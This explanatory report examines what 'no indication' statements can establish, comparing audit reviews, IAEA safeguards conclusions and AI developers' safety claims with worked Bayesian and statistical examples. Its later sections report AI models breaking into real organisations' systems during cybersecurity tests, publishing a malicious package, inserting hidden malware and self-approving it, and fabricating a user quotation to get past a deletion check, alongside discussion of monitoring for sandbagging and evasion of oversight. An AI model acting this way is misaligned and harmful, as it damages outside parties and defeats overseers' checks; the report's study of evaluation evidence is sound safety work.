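# What "we found no indication" can establish in safety reporting

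## What a negative certification says

A negative certification is a formal statement that a search or review found no sign of a stated problem. Accountants issue them about company accounts, nuclear inspectors about states, intelligence agencies about threats, and AI developers about their own models. The work behind these statements varies a great deal, and so does how much a reader can safely infer from them, even though the wording is similar across fields.

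Accountants who review an organisation without a full audit usually report that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a serious error. The Canadian standard for such work, which appears in the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Limited Assurance Engagements* (2020), uses almost the same wording: "no matter(s) has come to the attention of the practitioner" that gives reason to believe the subject departs significantly from the criteria. The accountant writes for whoever commissioned the review and others likely to rely on it, such as a lender or a legislature. These readers accept a review when an audit would cost too much or take too long.

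The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) reported that the secretariat had found "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities" for 74 states. The report goes to the agency's Board of Governors, where member governments use it to praise some states and press others. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted the favourable conclusion for 75 states in 2025 and called on Iran, where inspectors could not verify stocks of highly enriched uranium, to return to full compliance. A favourable conclusion also lets the agency inspect a state's declared sites less often and less intensively. States publicise these conclusions too. Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, quoted the head of the Emirati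 nuclear regulator, who cited the country's fourth such conclusion in a row as evidence of its "unwavering commitment" to transparency.

The newest of these practices comes from AI developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance on a test), and that it also found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running strategic deception or evasion of oversight. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different levels of safeguards, Fable for general use and Mythos for vetted users.

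A system card is the document an AI developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety judgements. Anthropic published this one on 1 September 2026, and anyone can read it, including regulators, outside researchers and customers deciding what to entrust to the model. A risk report is a developer's periodic assessment of the danger from all its models together. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models and actions as of 15 July, and raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity testing. The system card had the narrower task of assessing what one new model changed. Anthropic itself acted on the statement in making this assessment. It judged that nothing in its alignment findings, including the monitoring result, implied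 more risk than its previous most capable model posed, and it left the estimate at "low".

### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose a family has lost a front-door key. If the key is in the house, they can keep the lock. If it isn't, a stranger may have it, and they should buy a new lock. The father asks his daughter about the key, and she could give any of four answers: "I haven't seen it," "I looked and didn't find it," "It isn't in the house," or "I can't rule out that it's in the house."

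A speaker who says "we are not aware of X" is making a claim only about what they know. A daughter who is asked whether she has seen a key can truthfully say no without getting out of bed. Her answer is still some evidence if she would have seen the key without searching, for example on the breakfast table. In March 2026, during military operations in the Middle East, the head of the IAEA (2026) told the board that "we have no indication that nuclear facilities have been hit" in Iran or elsewhere in the region. Iran's nuclear regulator was not responding when the agency tried to contact it. Monitors in neighbouring countries showed no rise in radiation, but a strike that released no radiation would not have changed those readings. His statement accurately described the information he had, but he had little.

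A speaker who says "We looked and did not find X" also asserts that somebody searched. The speaker misleads if nobody did, or if the search found X and the speaker kept quiet. But the statement can be true even if X exists. If the key turns up under the sofa next week, the daughter will still have looked and not found it. Likewise, Anthropic's sentence about its monitoring would not become false if someone later discovered that Mythos 5.1 had sandbagged a test. The search behind such a statement can be extensive. For its 2024 statement, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 sites.

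"We conclude that X is absent" is a claim about the place searched, rather than about the search. If the daughter concludes that the key is not in the house and it is under the sofa, she is wrong however carefully she looked, and the family has bought a lock it did not need. After listing what it did not find in the 74 states, the IAEA secretariat drew its conclusion in a separate sentence. It "concluded that, for these States, all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* requires the agency to have first done enough inspection work, evaluated all the relevant information it holds about the state and dealt with any anomalies.

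Anthropic "determined" that Mythos 5.1 does not cross a threshold it calls CB-2, the point at which a model could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Its reasons included the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic held this judgement "with some uncertainty", but it is still a claim of absence, and Anthropic is responsible for it if the model turns out to cross the threshold.

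"We cannot rule X out" means that the evidence is too weak to exclude X. X may still be very unlikely, though readers often take the phrase as a warning. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run online influence campaigns, and the score fell in the range the company associates with its higher tier of concern. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (models score too near the top for it to tell them apart) and the targets were simulated people.

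A reader also needs to know what the organization will do about the remaining doubt. Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and it applied the protections that a model past the threshold would need.

Most of these claims can be true together. The daughter may not have seen the key, may have looked without finding it, and may still be unable to rule out that it is behind the piano. But she cannot also claim that it is not in the house. In 2023, the IAEA made the same distinction for 45 states whose agreements give inspectors fewer powers. It looked for signs of undeclared material there but wrote that it could not provide "credible assurance of the absence" of such material.

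Readers cannot tell from the wording alone which claim a speaker is making. "No indication" meant little more than unawareness in the March 2026 remarks, but in the annual statement it means the result of a year's evaluation. Rules reproduced by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada require an accountant to carry out procedures before using the phrase "come to our attention", and to investigate further if something looks seriously wrong. The phrase therefore means "we looked and did not find", although it sounds more passive. When Anthropic writes about cyberattacks that it has "yet to see novel offensive capability", a reader has to check the test results to learn how hard it looked.

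Retelling blurs the claims further. Rasheed wrote that the IAEA's finding for the Emirates "confirms that all declared nuclear material remains in peaceful use". The agency used the weaker verb "concluded", but made a broader claim, about "all nuclear material". It uses "declared" for states about which it can conclude less.

### The parts of the statement

Every negative certification has six parts, whether or not the speaker states them: who searched, when, where, what exactly they were looking for, how good the search was, and what they would have counted as finding it. The daughter's note on the kitchen table, "Looked for the key, no sign of it," specifies none of them.

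| Part | The lost key | IAEA, statement for 2023 | Anthropic, monitoring result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing sought | The front-door key | Diversion of declared material; undeclared production at declared sites; undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state | Sandbagging; overtly malicious actions; long-horizon strategic deception or evasion of oversight |
| Where the search looked | Seven of ten rooms | The state's own declarations, inspections, open sources and information from third parties | Internal traffic, both ordinary use and test transcripts |
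| How good it was | Twenty minutes, no furniture moved | No figure in the statement | No detection rate beside the claim; the method is in the August 2026 risk report |
| What would have counted | A key that turns in the lock | An indication that, in the agency's judgement, raises a safeguards concern | Malice had to be overt, deception and evasion strategic and long-horizon |
| Who searched | The daughter | The agency's secretariat | The developer, through an automated pipeline that uses an older Claude model as the monitor |
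| Date | Saturday morning | Calendar year 2023 | Before publication on 1 September 2026 |

Anthropic wrote "our monitoring" in its summary and specified "our automated offline monitoring" only some ninety pages later, beside a description of the traffic. Someone who reads only the summary cannot tell whether people or software did the monitoring.

Three terms describe how good a search was. Coverage is the share of possible locations that the search examined, which for the daughter is seven rooms in ten. The detection rate is the chance that a search reports the problem if it is there. Low coverage reduces the detection rate, but full coverage does not guarantee a high one, since she may walk through every room and miss a key under a newspaper. The false alarm rate is the chance that a search reports the problem if it is not there, as when she mistakenly brings back the shed key.

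If she comes back with nothing, she has a null result, meaning that a test or search found nothing. How much this should change her father's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the problem exists divided by its probability if the problem does not exist. Here the result is that she found no key, and the problem is that a key is somewhere in the house.

Her father can estimate her detection rate with planted cases, which are known examples he adds to the material to measure how many a search finds. If he hides twenty spare keys before she starts and she finds twelve, his estimate is 60 percent, though it may not hold for keys in places where he wouldn't hide them.

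A further difficulty in testing AI models is that an ability may not show until the tester draws it out. Getting a model to show the most it can do on a test is called elicitation. Suppose the key has a tag that beeps only when somebody presses a button on a phone. A searcher who listens for the beep but never presses the button will hear nothing, wherever the key is.

A threshold is the standard a finding must meet before the reporter counts it as the problem. Someone looking for a key that opens the front door could find half of a broken key and still report finding no key. Through monitoring, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 had gotten past a check on deletions by fabricating a quotation from the user. The company reported this among rare cases of the model working around restrictions, which occurred in less than 0.01% of monitored completions, but did not count it as long-horizon strategic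 deception.

Accountants grade the work as a whole. Reasonable assurance is a positive opinion based on the fuller work of an audit. The daughter would have to empty the drawers and move the piano before giving one. Limited assurance, also called negative assurance, is a conclusion based on less work, worded as "nothing has come to our attention". Her twenty minutes could support this kind of conclusion.

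Searchers differ in skill and in what they stand to lose. Executives who certify their own company's financial controls could be blamed for any material weakness they find, so readers may want someone else to look. A material weakness is a flaw in those controls serious enough that a significant misstatement could reasonably slip through, and it can exist even when no misstatement has occurred.

A negative certification covers only the period up to its date, since a key, for example, can go missing afterward. For a new AI model, the date also limits how much evidence there was to search. Anthropic acknowledged that by the time of the August risk report, people inside the company had used Mythos 5.1 less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and that this somewhat weakened the evidence from its alignment assessment.

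## How far an unsuccessful search should change belief

Suppose accountants review 1,000 companies, 200 of which have a material weakness. Their detection rate is 90%, so they report 180 of the flawed companies and miss 20. Their false alarm rate is 5%, so they also report 40 of the 800 sound companies and clear the other 760. Before the review, a reader should think a company picked at random is 20% likely to be flawed. If the accountants find nothing wrong with it, the reader should lower that estimate to about 2.6%, because 20 of the 780 companies with no reported weakness are flawed.

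The general rule is easiest to state in odds, meaning the chance that a problem exists divided by the chance that it does not. The odds start at 200 to 800. Once the reader sets aside every company that the reviewers reported, the flawed group has shrunk to 10% of its size (1 minus the detection rate) and the sound group to 95% (1 minus the false alarm rate). So:

odds after a null result = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false alarm rate)

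The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio of the null result. Here it is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, and it cuts the odds from 1:4 to 1:38. The table below keeps the starting belief at 20% and the false alarm rate at 5%, and varies the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Flawed companies cleared | Sound companies cleared | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
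| 90% | 20 | 760 | 0.11 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 100 | 760 | 0.53 | 11.6% |
| 10% | 180 | 760 | 0.95 | 19.1% |

Reviewers who catch one flaw in ten leave the reader almost where they started, even if they worked hard and reported honestly.

The false alarm rate matters less as long as it is small. If it rose from 5% to 20% while the detection rate stayed at 90%, the belief after a null result would rise only from 2.6% to 3.0%. It matters a great deal when it is close to the detection rate. If reviewers flag flawed and sound companies equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a null result should not change the reader's belief. A null result could even raise the belief that a company is flawed. If fraudulent companies keep tidier books than honest ones, reviewers might flag 10% of the flawed companies and 20% of the sound ones, and a clean review would then raise that belief from 20% to 22%.

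The reader also needs a starting belief, which is not in the searcher's statement. If a regulator already thought a company was 80% likely to be flawed, a clean review with a 90% detection rate only lowers that probability to about 30%.

### Absence of evidence

Under the rule, a search that finds nothing lowers the odds that a problem exists whenever searchers are more likely to report a problem when there is one than when there isn't. People who want to discount a null result often say that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Taken literally, this is exactly right only when the two reporting rates are equal, as they are when nobody searched and both are zero.

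A clinical trial can find no significant difference between two treatments and give almost no reason to change belief about whether they differ. A trial's detection rate is its power, the chance of a statistically significant result if the treatments really differ by a stated amount. Its false alarm rate is usually 5%. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared a drug, octreotide, with an injection treatment for bleeding from enlarged veins. The researchers reported that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. This gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they cared about, the same as the false alarm rate. "No significant difference" therefore had a 95% chance of being the result whether the treatments differed by that amount or not at all, so its likelihood ratio was 1. The researchers concluded that the treatments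 were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

Trials this small were extreme cases, but many others were also too small to detect large effects reliably. Altman and Bland cited a survey of 71 trials from 1978 and 1979 that had found no significant difference. Only 30% of them were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. Missing a real effect could have serious consequences. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, only five showed a significant benefit, and doctors were slow to recognise the value of the treatment. When researchers pooled the trials, they found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland advised readers who hear that there is "no evidence" of a harm to ask first whether anyone has any data, and then what size of effect the data do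 not rule out.

The philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) accepted that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is literally false. He proposed reading it charitably, as the claim that in many interesting cases absence of evidence is only very weak evidence of absence. His main example was the search for fossils intermediate between two species. Few animals leave fossils and diggers find few of those, so an expedition that finds no intermediate fossils barely weakens the case that the two species share an ancestor.

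Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, replied that the problem is disagreement about the detection rate. Suppose diggers are looking for a fossil of an intermediate animal that may never have lived. If they find one, everyone should be convinced that the animal lived, however likely the diggers were to succeed, because an animal that never lived leaves no fossils. If they find nothing, everyone can agree that this counts slightly against the animal's existence, but how much it counts depends on where the animal lived, how it died and where the expedition dug. Scientists can reasonably differ on all of these. One may conclude that the animal never existed and another that nobody has dug enough, and the null result cannot settle their disagreement. Strevens therefore reads the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as a claim that absence of evidence is typically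 not *objective* evidence of absence.

This reading fits negative certifications better than Sober's does. Neither the IAEA's statement for 2023 nor Anthropic's monitoring result came with a detection rate, so readers have to assume one. Suppose two readers both start with a 20% probability that there was something to find. If one assumes a 90% detection rate and the other assumes 10%, the first will end at 2.6% and the second at 19.1%, and both will have reasoned correctly. Strevens's objection weakens once somebody measures the rate, for example by planting cases and counting how many the search detects.

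According to the philosopher Matthew Brewer, an 1895 article credited the slogan to the geologist Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from missing evidence. Some of his colleagues thought that the sea had once covered the land and that drifting ice had dropped the foreign rocks found there. Bell answered that a sea that high would have left traces in innumerable places, and there were hardly any. In this report's terms, he was claiming a high detection rate.

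Brewer also defends inferences from absence where the detection rate is low. Some geologists think that a rock called blueschist forms only when one tectonic plate slides beneath another. They find none from certain early periods, so they conclude that plate tectonics was not operating then. Others suspect that erosion or heat destroyed the rock. Brewer argues that treating the absence as real is worthwhile because it gives researchers definite things to check, such as whether blueschist would have survived. That is a good reason to adopt a working assumption, but it gives a lender or a regulator little reason to feel reassured unless the checks show that the evidence would have lasted.

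### Many clean trials

A search of an AI model often consists of running it on a task and seeing whether it does anything wrong. If the model misbehaves only some of the time, a single run will often miss it. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave AI agents office tasks in a simulated company and compared the company's database before and after each run. One task required the agent to wait for a board's approval before making a change. Claude Opus 4.6 made the change without approval in 5 of 32 runs, so a single run would have missed the problem 84% of the time. Across 13 pairs of model and task in which Khurdi had seen damage while developing the test, a single run missed the damage 80% of the time on average.

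Repeating the test helps if the runs are independent, meaning the outcome of one does not change the chances in another. If the model misbehaves with probability p on each run, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the task that Opus 4.6 got wrong, that chance falls below 5% after 18 runs.

Testers usually do not know p, and want to work backwards from the clean runs to the highest rate that remains plausible. The convention is to find the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

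(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the rate, is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. They restricted it to more than 30 cases. After ten operations without complications, the formula gives a bound of 30%, while the exact calculation gives 26%.

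After 300 trials without misbehavior, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A model that misbehaved in 1% of trials would have had about a 4.9% chance of not misbehaving in any of the 300.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warned that people who use the upper bound as a cautious estimate can go wrong when they feed it into later calculations. A company that multiplies 1% by a million uses will plan for 10,000 incidents, though the data are compatible with none. Even when an analyst claims no prior knowledge, the estimate depends on the starting assumption. If the analyst treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand, 300 clean trials give an average estimate of 0.33%. Another standard choice, which puts more weight on the extremes, gives 0.17%. Winkler and colleagues preferred to state what is already known about the risk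 and use it.

The assumption most likely to fail is that repeated searches are independent. Suppose the family thinks there is a 20% chance that the key is in the house, and the daughter has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. If each search gave her a fresh 50% chance, ten unsuccessful searches would bring the family's belief down to about 0.02%. But suppose half the places where the key could be are under furniture, and she finds everything in the open but never looks under the furniture. Her first search brings the belief down to 11%, and the next nine leave it there. The likelihood ratio can't fall below the share of cases that every search would miss.

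Test prompts for AI models often share blind spots of this kind, because their writers produce many versions of a few templates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied a standard correction from survey research. If m prompts come from each template, and the correlation between answers within a template is ρ, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ gives a rough count of independent prompts. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 300 prompts count as about 88 independent ones, and the 1% bound rises to roughly 3.4%. The correction treats correlation only as a source of noise, so it does not account for a class of prompts that nobody thought to write.

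Readers usually lack the figures they need to make the correction. Kaur examined the 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal for 4 of 328 harmful prompts. Treating the prompts as 328 independent trials puts the rate between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and counted prompts rather than responses. Users receive individual responses, and nobody outside the company can work out how many of the 1,640 were harmful.

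### A low rate and an inability

Finding no dangerous answers in 300 trials supports the claim that a model gives them in fewer than 1% of trials, but not that it cannot give them. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 200 attempts on average has a 22% chance of giving none in 300 trials. Someone who then makes 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of getting at least one.

A single dangerous answer refutes the claim "cannot". Testers can still support the claim "below 1%" after one dangerous answer, but they need 473 trials instead of 299 to reach the same level of confidence.

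Kaur points out that changing the prompts, the scoring or the sampling changes the measured rate even if the model stays the same. A bound from one set of prompts therefore applies to real use only if the prompts resemble what users will type. She compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two common sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, though, and the test prompts may be closer to what attackers write.

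### What clean prompts can distinguish

Kaur mainly asks how much a set of harmful prompts can show when a model answers none of them harmfully. Her best-known case uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and two possible models. One gives harmful answers at a rate of 0.001 and the other at 0.0005, the kind of halving that developers often claim as an improvement. The likelihood ratio of a clean result, for the higher rate against the lower, is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77. A reader who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should still give the higher one a 44% chance. The result changes belief so little because both models would usually pass all 520 prompts, the worse one with a probability of 59%.

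The same prompts do much better with a common harm. If the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07. Kaur calculated how many clean, independent prompts a tester would need for claims of different strengths:

| What the clean result should achieve | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of this rate against a rate half as high | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
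| Give a model with this rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The 299 prompts that suffice to bound a rate at 1% come from the same calculation as the "3/n" rule, without the rounding. Distinguishing a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate with much confidence takes more prompts, because a clean record would be somewhat surprising for a model at 0.5% too.

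How far down the table a tester has to go depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, the evidence has to cut the odds that the model is unsafe a hundredfold. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur looked at had 2,100 prompts, which is more than enough for harms at a rate of 1% but too few by a factor of about 44 for harms at 0.01%. These figures depend on harm rates that she assumed from published estimates, since developers have published few measurements of their own.

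Kaur uses the calculation to defend safety tests against critics who consider them nearly worthless, and she observes that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a harmful answer. With 520 prompts and a rate of 1%, she puts the advantage at 1.4 times. But a model with a 1% rate should give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three. A single harmful answer is fewer than expected at either rate, so it also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than a clean result does. For rarer harms, one harmful answer favours the higher rate. At a rate of 0.1%, it raises the odds of the worse model by a factor of 1.54.

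Adding prompts is also an inefficient way to lower the likelihood ratio. Kaur generalises the calculation to any method of drawing out harmful behaviour. If the method succeeds against unsafe models with probability q₁ and against acceptably safe ones with probability q₀, then n independent failures have a likelihood ratio of [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ. If a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt gives a ratio of 0.11. Reaching the same ratio with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 failures if each prompt had a success probability of 0.001 against unsafe models and 0.0005 against safe ones.

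Even a skilled team learns little from a failure if it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones. Five failures by that team are slightly weaker evidence than one failure by the team that distinguishes safe from unsafe models well. Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula, and they do not describe any actual team. Readers need an attack's success rate on both unsafe and safe models, so developers who publish only a single success rate leave out half of what is needed. Kaur also cautions against counting every message in an attack as a trial, because an expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, has made one attempt.

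### Whether a null result can show incapability

Kaur makes a stronger claim about whether a model can produce a harmful output under any method of elicitation. She writes that a null result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 on this question, however many prompts the tester uses, because testing a model that can produce such an output would also give a null result almost every time.

A failed search is weak evidence of incapability when the output is rare and the prompts are few. If a capable model gives the dangerous answer once in 100,000 prompts, 520 clean prompts have a likelihood ratio of 0.995. But after 300,000 independent clean prompts, the ratio would be 0.05. By Kaur's general formula, a tester with a good method needs far fewer prompts. Suppose a team can get the answer from 90% of capable models and never gets it from an incapable one. One failed attempt then has a ratio of 0.1,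 which is substantial evidence of incapability and lowers a reader's probability that the model is capable from 20% to 2.4%.

Her claim still holds for the difficulty with "any method". Some capable models might give the answer only to a method that the team does not know. If these make up 10% of capable models, repeating the attempt can never bring the ratio below 0.1, for the same reason that the daughter's later searches were useless. A null result can make incapability likely without establishing it, and how likely depends on the share of capable models that the method would expose.

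To estimate that share, testers need models they know have the ability, which Kaur calls positive controls. She says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their methods succeed on them. The estimate would be too high for a model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms.

### Putting the burden on the claim of absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, turns these calculations into a formal test. The tester sets a threshold in advance, such as success in 1% of trials, and assumes that the model's success rate is at or above it. The tester can conclude that the true rate is lower only if the result would be improbable for such a model. A run of 100 trials without a success is not enough, because a model with a 1% success rate would produce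 no successes in 100 trials more than a third of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied the test to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations were underpowered. The evaluators had reported that a dangerous capability was absent, but had run too few trials for the thresholds implied by their own policy claims. The capabilities may still have been absent, but readers of those evaluations, like the doctors who read about octreotide, can't tell from the reported results.

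A stricter test can also disadvantage developers by failing models that are below the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, well under a 1% threshold, still has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials, which would be enough to fail it. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi let the tester update the likelihood ratio after each trial and stop as soon as it is decisive. This takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

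They also correct for testing many capabilities at once. If a model is exactly at the threshold on ten independent capabilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, there is a 40% chance that at least one test will wrongly clear it. The simplest correction divides the 5% by ten, which raises the requirement from 299 clean trials per capability to 528.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn that strict corrections of this kind can hide real risks in studies of uplift, the extent to which an AI model increases a person's ability to do harm. They and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi both want to avoid missing a dangerous model, but their recommendations seem opposed because they start from different assumptions. Researchers in an ordinary uplift study assume that the model makes no difference and look for evidence that it does, so a stricter standard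 makes danger harder to report. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi assume that the model is dangerous, so being stricter makes it harder to report that the model is safe.

### Showing that a difference is small

Many safety claims are comparisons, such as Anthropic's judgement that its new model's alignment findings implied no more risk than its previous most capable model posed. The usual statistical test looks for evidence of a difference, and a tester who uses few enough questions will almost never find any. According to a University of Oxford account of work by its researchers and others, about half of research papers and conference presentations make the mistake of treating a non-significant result as "no effect".

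Equivalence testing also reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first declares a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then runs two one-sided tests, one in each direction, to see whether the data rule out a difference as large as the margin. If both succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin, and the researcher may call the two things equivalent. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), on whether shrinking a model to save computing power changes its behaviour, used this method and committed beforehand not to interpret "failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

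Under this procedure, a small study no longer helps someone who hopes to report no difference. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions safely, and testers give each a separate set of 200. The 90% confidence interval for the difference extends almost 5 percentage points on either side. Even if the two scores were identical, the testers would need more than 1,200 questions per model to claim equivalence within 2 points. For uplift studies, Vaccaro and colleagues similarly ask for equivalence tests whenever the result is not significant. They also ask for enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, which might be a fivefold increase in what people can do.

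*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows how the method separates whether an effect exists from whether it is large enough to matter. The paper tested whether models behave less safely inside scaffolds, the software that lets a model plan, use tools or work with copies of itself. It set the margin for equivalence at 2 percentage points, and only 4 of 12 comparisons met that standard. On a test of social bias, a scaffold called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, lowered scores by 0.21 points. The interval ran from a 0.72-point fall to a 0.31-point rise, entirely within the margin, so the result counted as equivalent. A scaffold with several cooperating agents lowered scores by 7.55 points, which did not. Across all the tests, ReAct's effect was statistically significant but within the margin, so the scaffold probably did change the models' behaviour, by an amount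 the researchers had decided in advance was too small to matter.

The margin remains a judgement that readers may want to dispute. The researchers chose 2 points as the smallest difference that might affect a decision to deploy a model, and noted that how much it matters depends on the starting score. Losing 2 points raises failures from 30% to 32% for a model that behaves safely 70% of the time, but doubles them from 2% to 4% for one that behaves safely 98% of the time.

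## What was searched and how much the search would have caught

A search of records can miss a problem at several points. The relevant record may lie outside the material searched, an automatic filter may discard it, or whoever reads it may not recognise what it shows. The detection rate is the product of the chances of getting through each stage:

detection rate = coverage × chance that the filter keeps the record × chance that the reader recognises the problem

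Suppose a search covers 95% of the places where a problem could be, its filter keeps 90% of the records that show a problem, and its readers recognise 80% of those. The search will catch about 68% of problems. Perfect readers would raise that only to about 86%, because they would never see the remaining records.

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed two very large searches of its own records, and enough is public about both to follow them stage by stage.

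### The search for unauthorised access

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether Claude had done anything similar during cybersecurity tests. Many such tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers tell a model to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

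Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In each incident, Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises.

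Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, in four runs, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. Before the search, Anthropic could truthfully have said that nobody had reported a break-in, but that would have been little evidence that none had happened.

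Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting. For speed, it used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. The agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August, while gathering records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They scanned the transcripts and found another incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed this fourth incident on 9 September.

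As far as anyone knows, the July search caught every incident in the transcripts it covered, but it found only three of the four incidents now known because its coverage was incomplete. The July statement was accurate about what Anthropic had reviewed, but a reader would have been wrong to assume that the 141,006 runs were all those in which Claude could have reached the internet. The fourth incident, from January, had gone unnoticed for about seven months, compared with about three months for the incidents from April, which Anthropic had thought were the earliest.

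Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (the group that tests models for dangerous abilities), many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and the logs of subagents, which are copies of a model that handle parts of a larger task. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and, Anthropic reported, no other cases of similar or worse severity.

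This search was about 3,400 times as large as the first, but its coverage did not grow in proportion, because coverage depends on where incidents could be. Many of the added transcripts came from settings where nobody had told Claude to attack anything. The important addition was probably the much smaller number of cybersecurity runs that the July search had overlooked.

The first stage could also have missed relevant transcripts. If a model reached an outside system through an internal relay, the transcript might show no public address, and the filter would then have discarded it before Claude read it. The phrase "similar or worse severity" also doesn't rule out less severe cases. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) said that models had used several misconfigurations in the company's own test environments, none of which led to a compromise of outside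 systems.

Some incidents were never in Anthropic's records. In late July the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 and other models deliberate internet access for a cybersecurity challenge. According to a commentary on the August risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), 10 of the 122 runs involved autonomous action against real targets, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, a model tried to add hidden malware to an open-source project and used a second account to approve its own change. The September assessment set this episode aside for later study. The finding of "no other cases" therefore covers only the transcripts that Anthropic scanned.

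### What finding the same four incidents shows

The four known incidents offer a rough test of the larger scan. If the scan has a detection rate of d, and each incident is an independent trial, its chance of finding all four is d⁴. Setting that chance at 5%, as in the bound for clean trials, gives

d⁴ = 0.05, so d ≈ 0.47

Because the scan found four out of four incidents, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is about 47%. A scan that misses a fifth of all incidents would still find all four 41% of the time.

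Suppose a reader thought there was a 20% chance that the records held one more serious incident. If the scan's detection rate is 47%, its failure to find one lowers that chance to about 12%. If the rate is 83%, the chance falls to 4%. The 83% figure is the average estimate for someone who considered every rate equally likely before seeing the four successes. In either case, the reader should feel somewhat reassured but can't rule out another incident.

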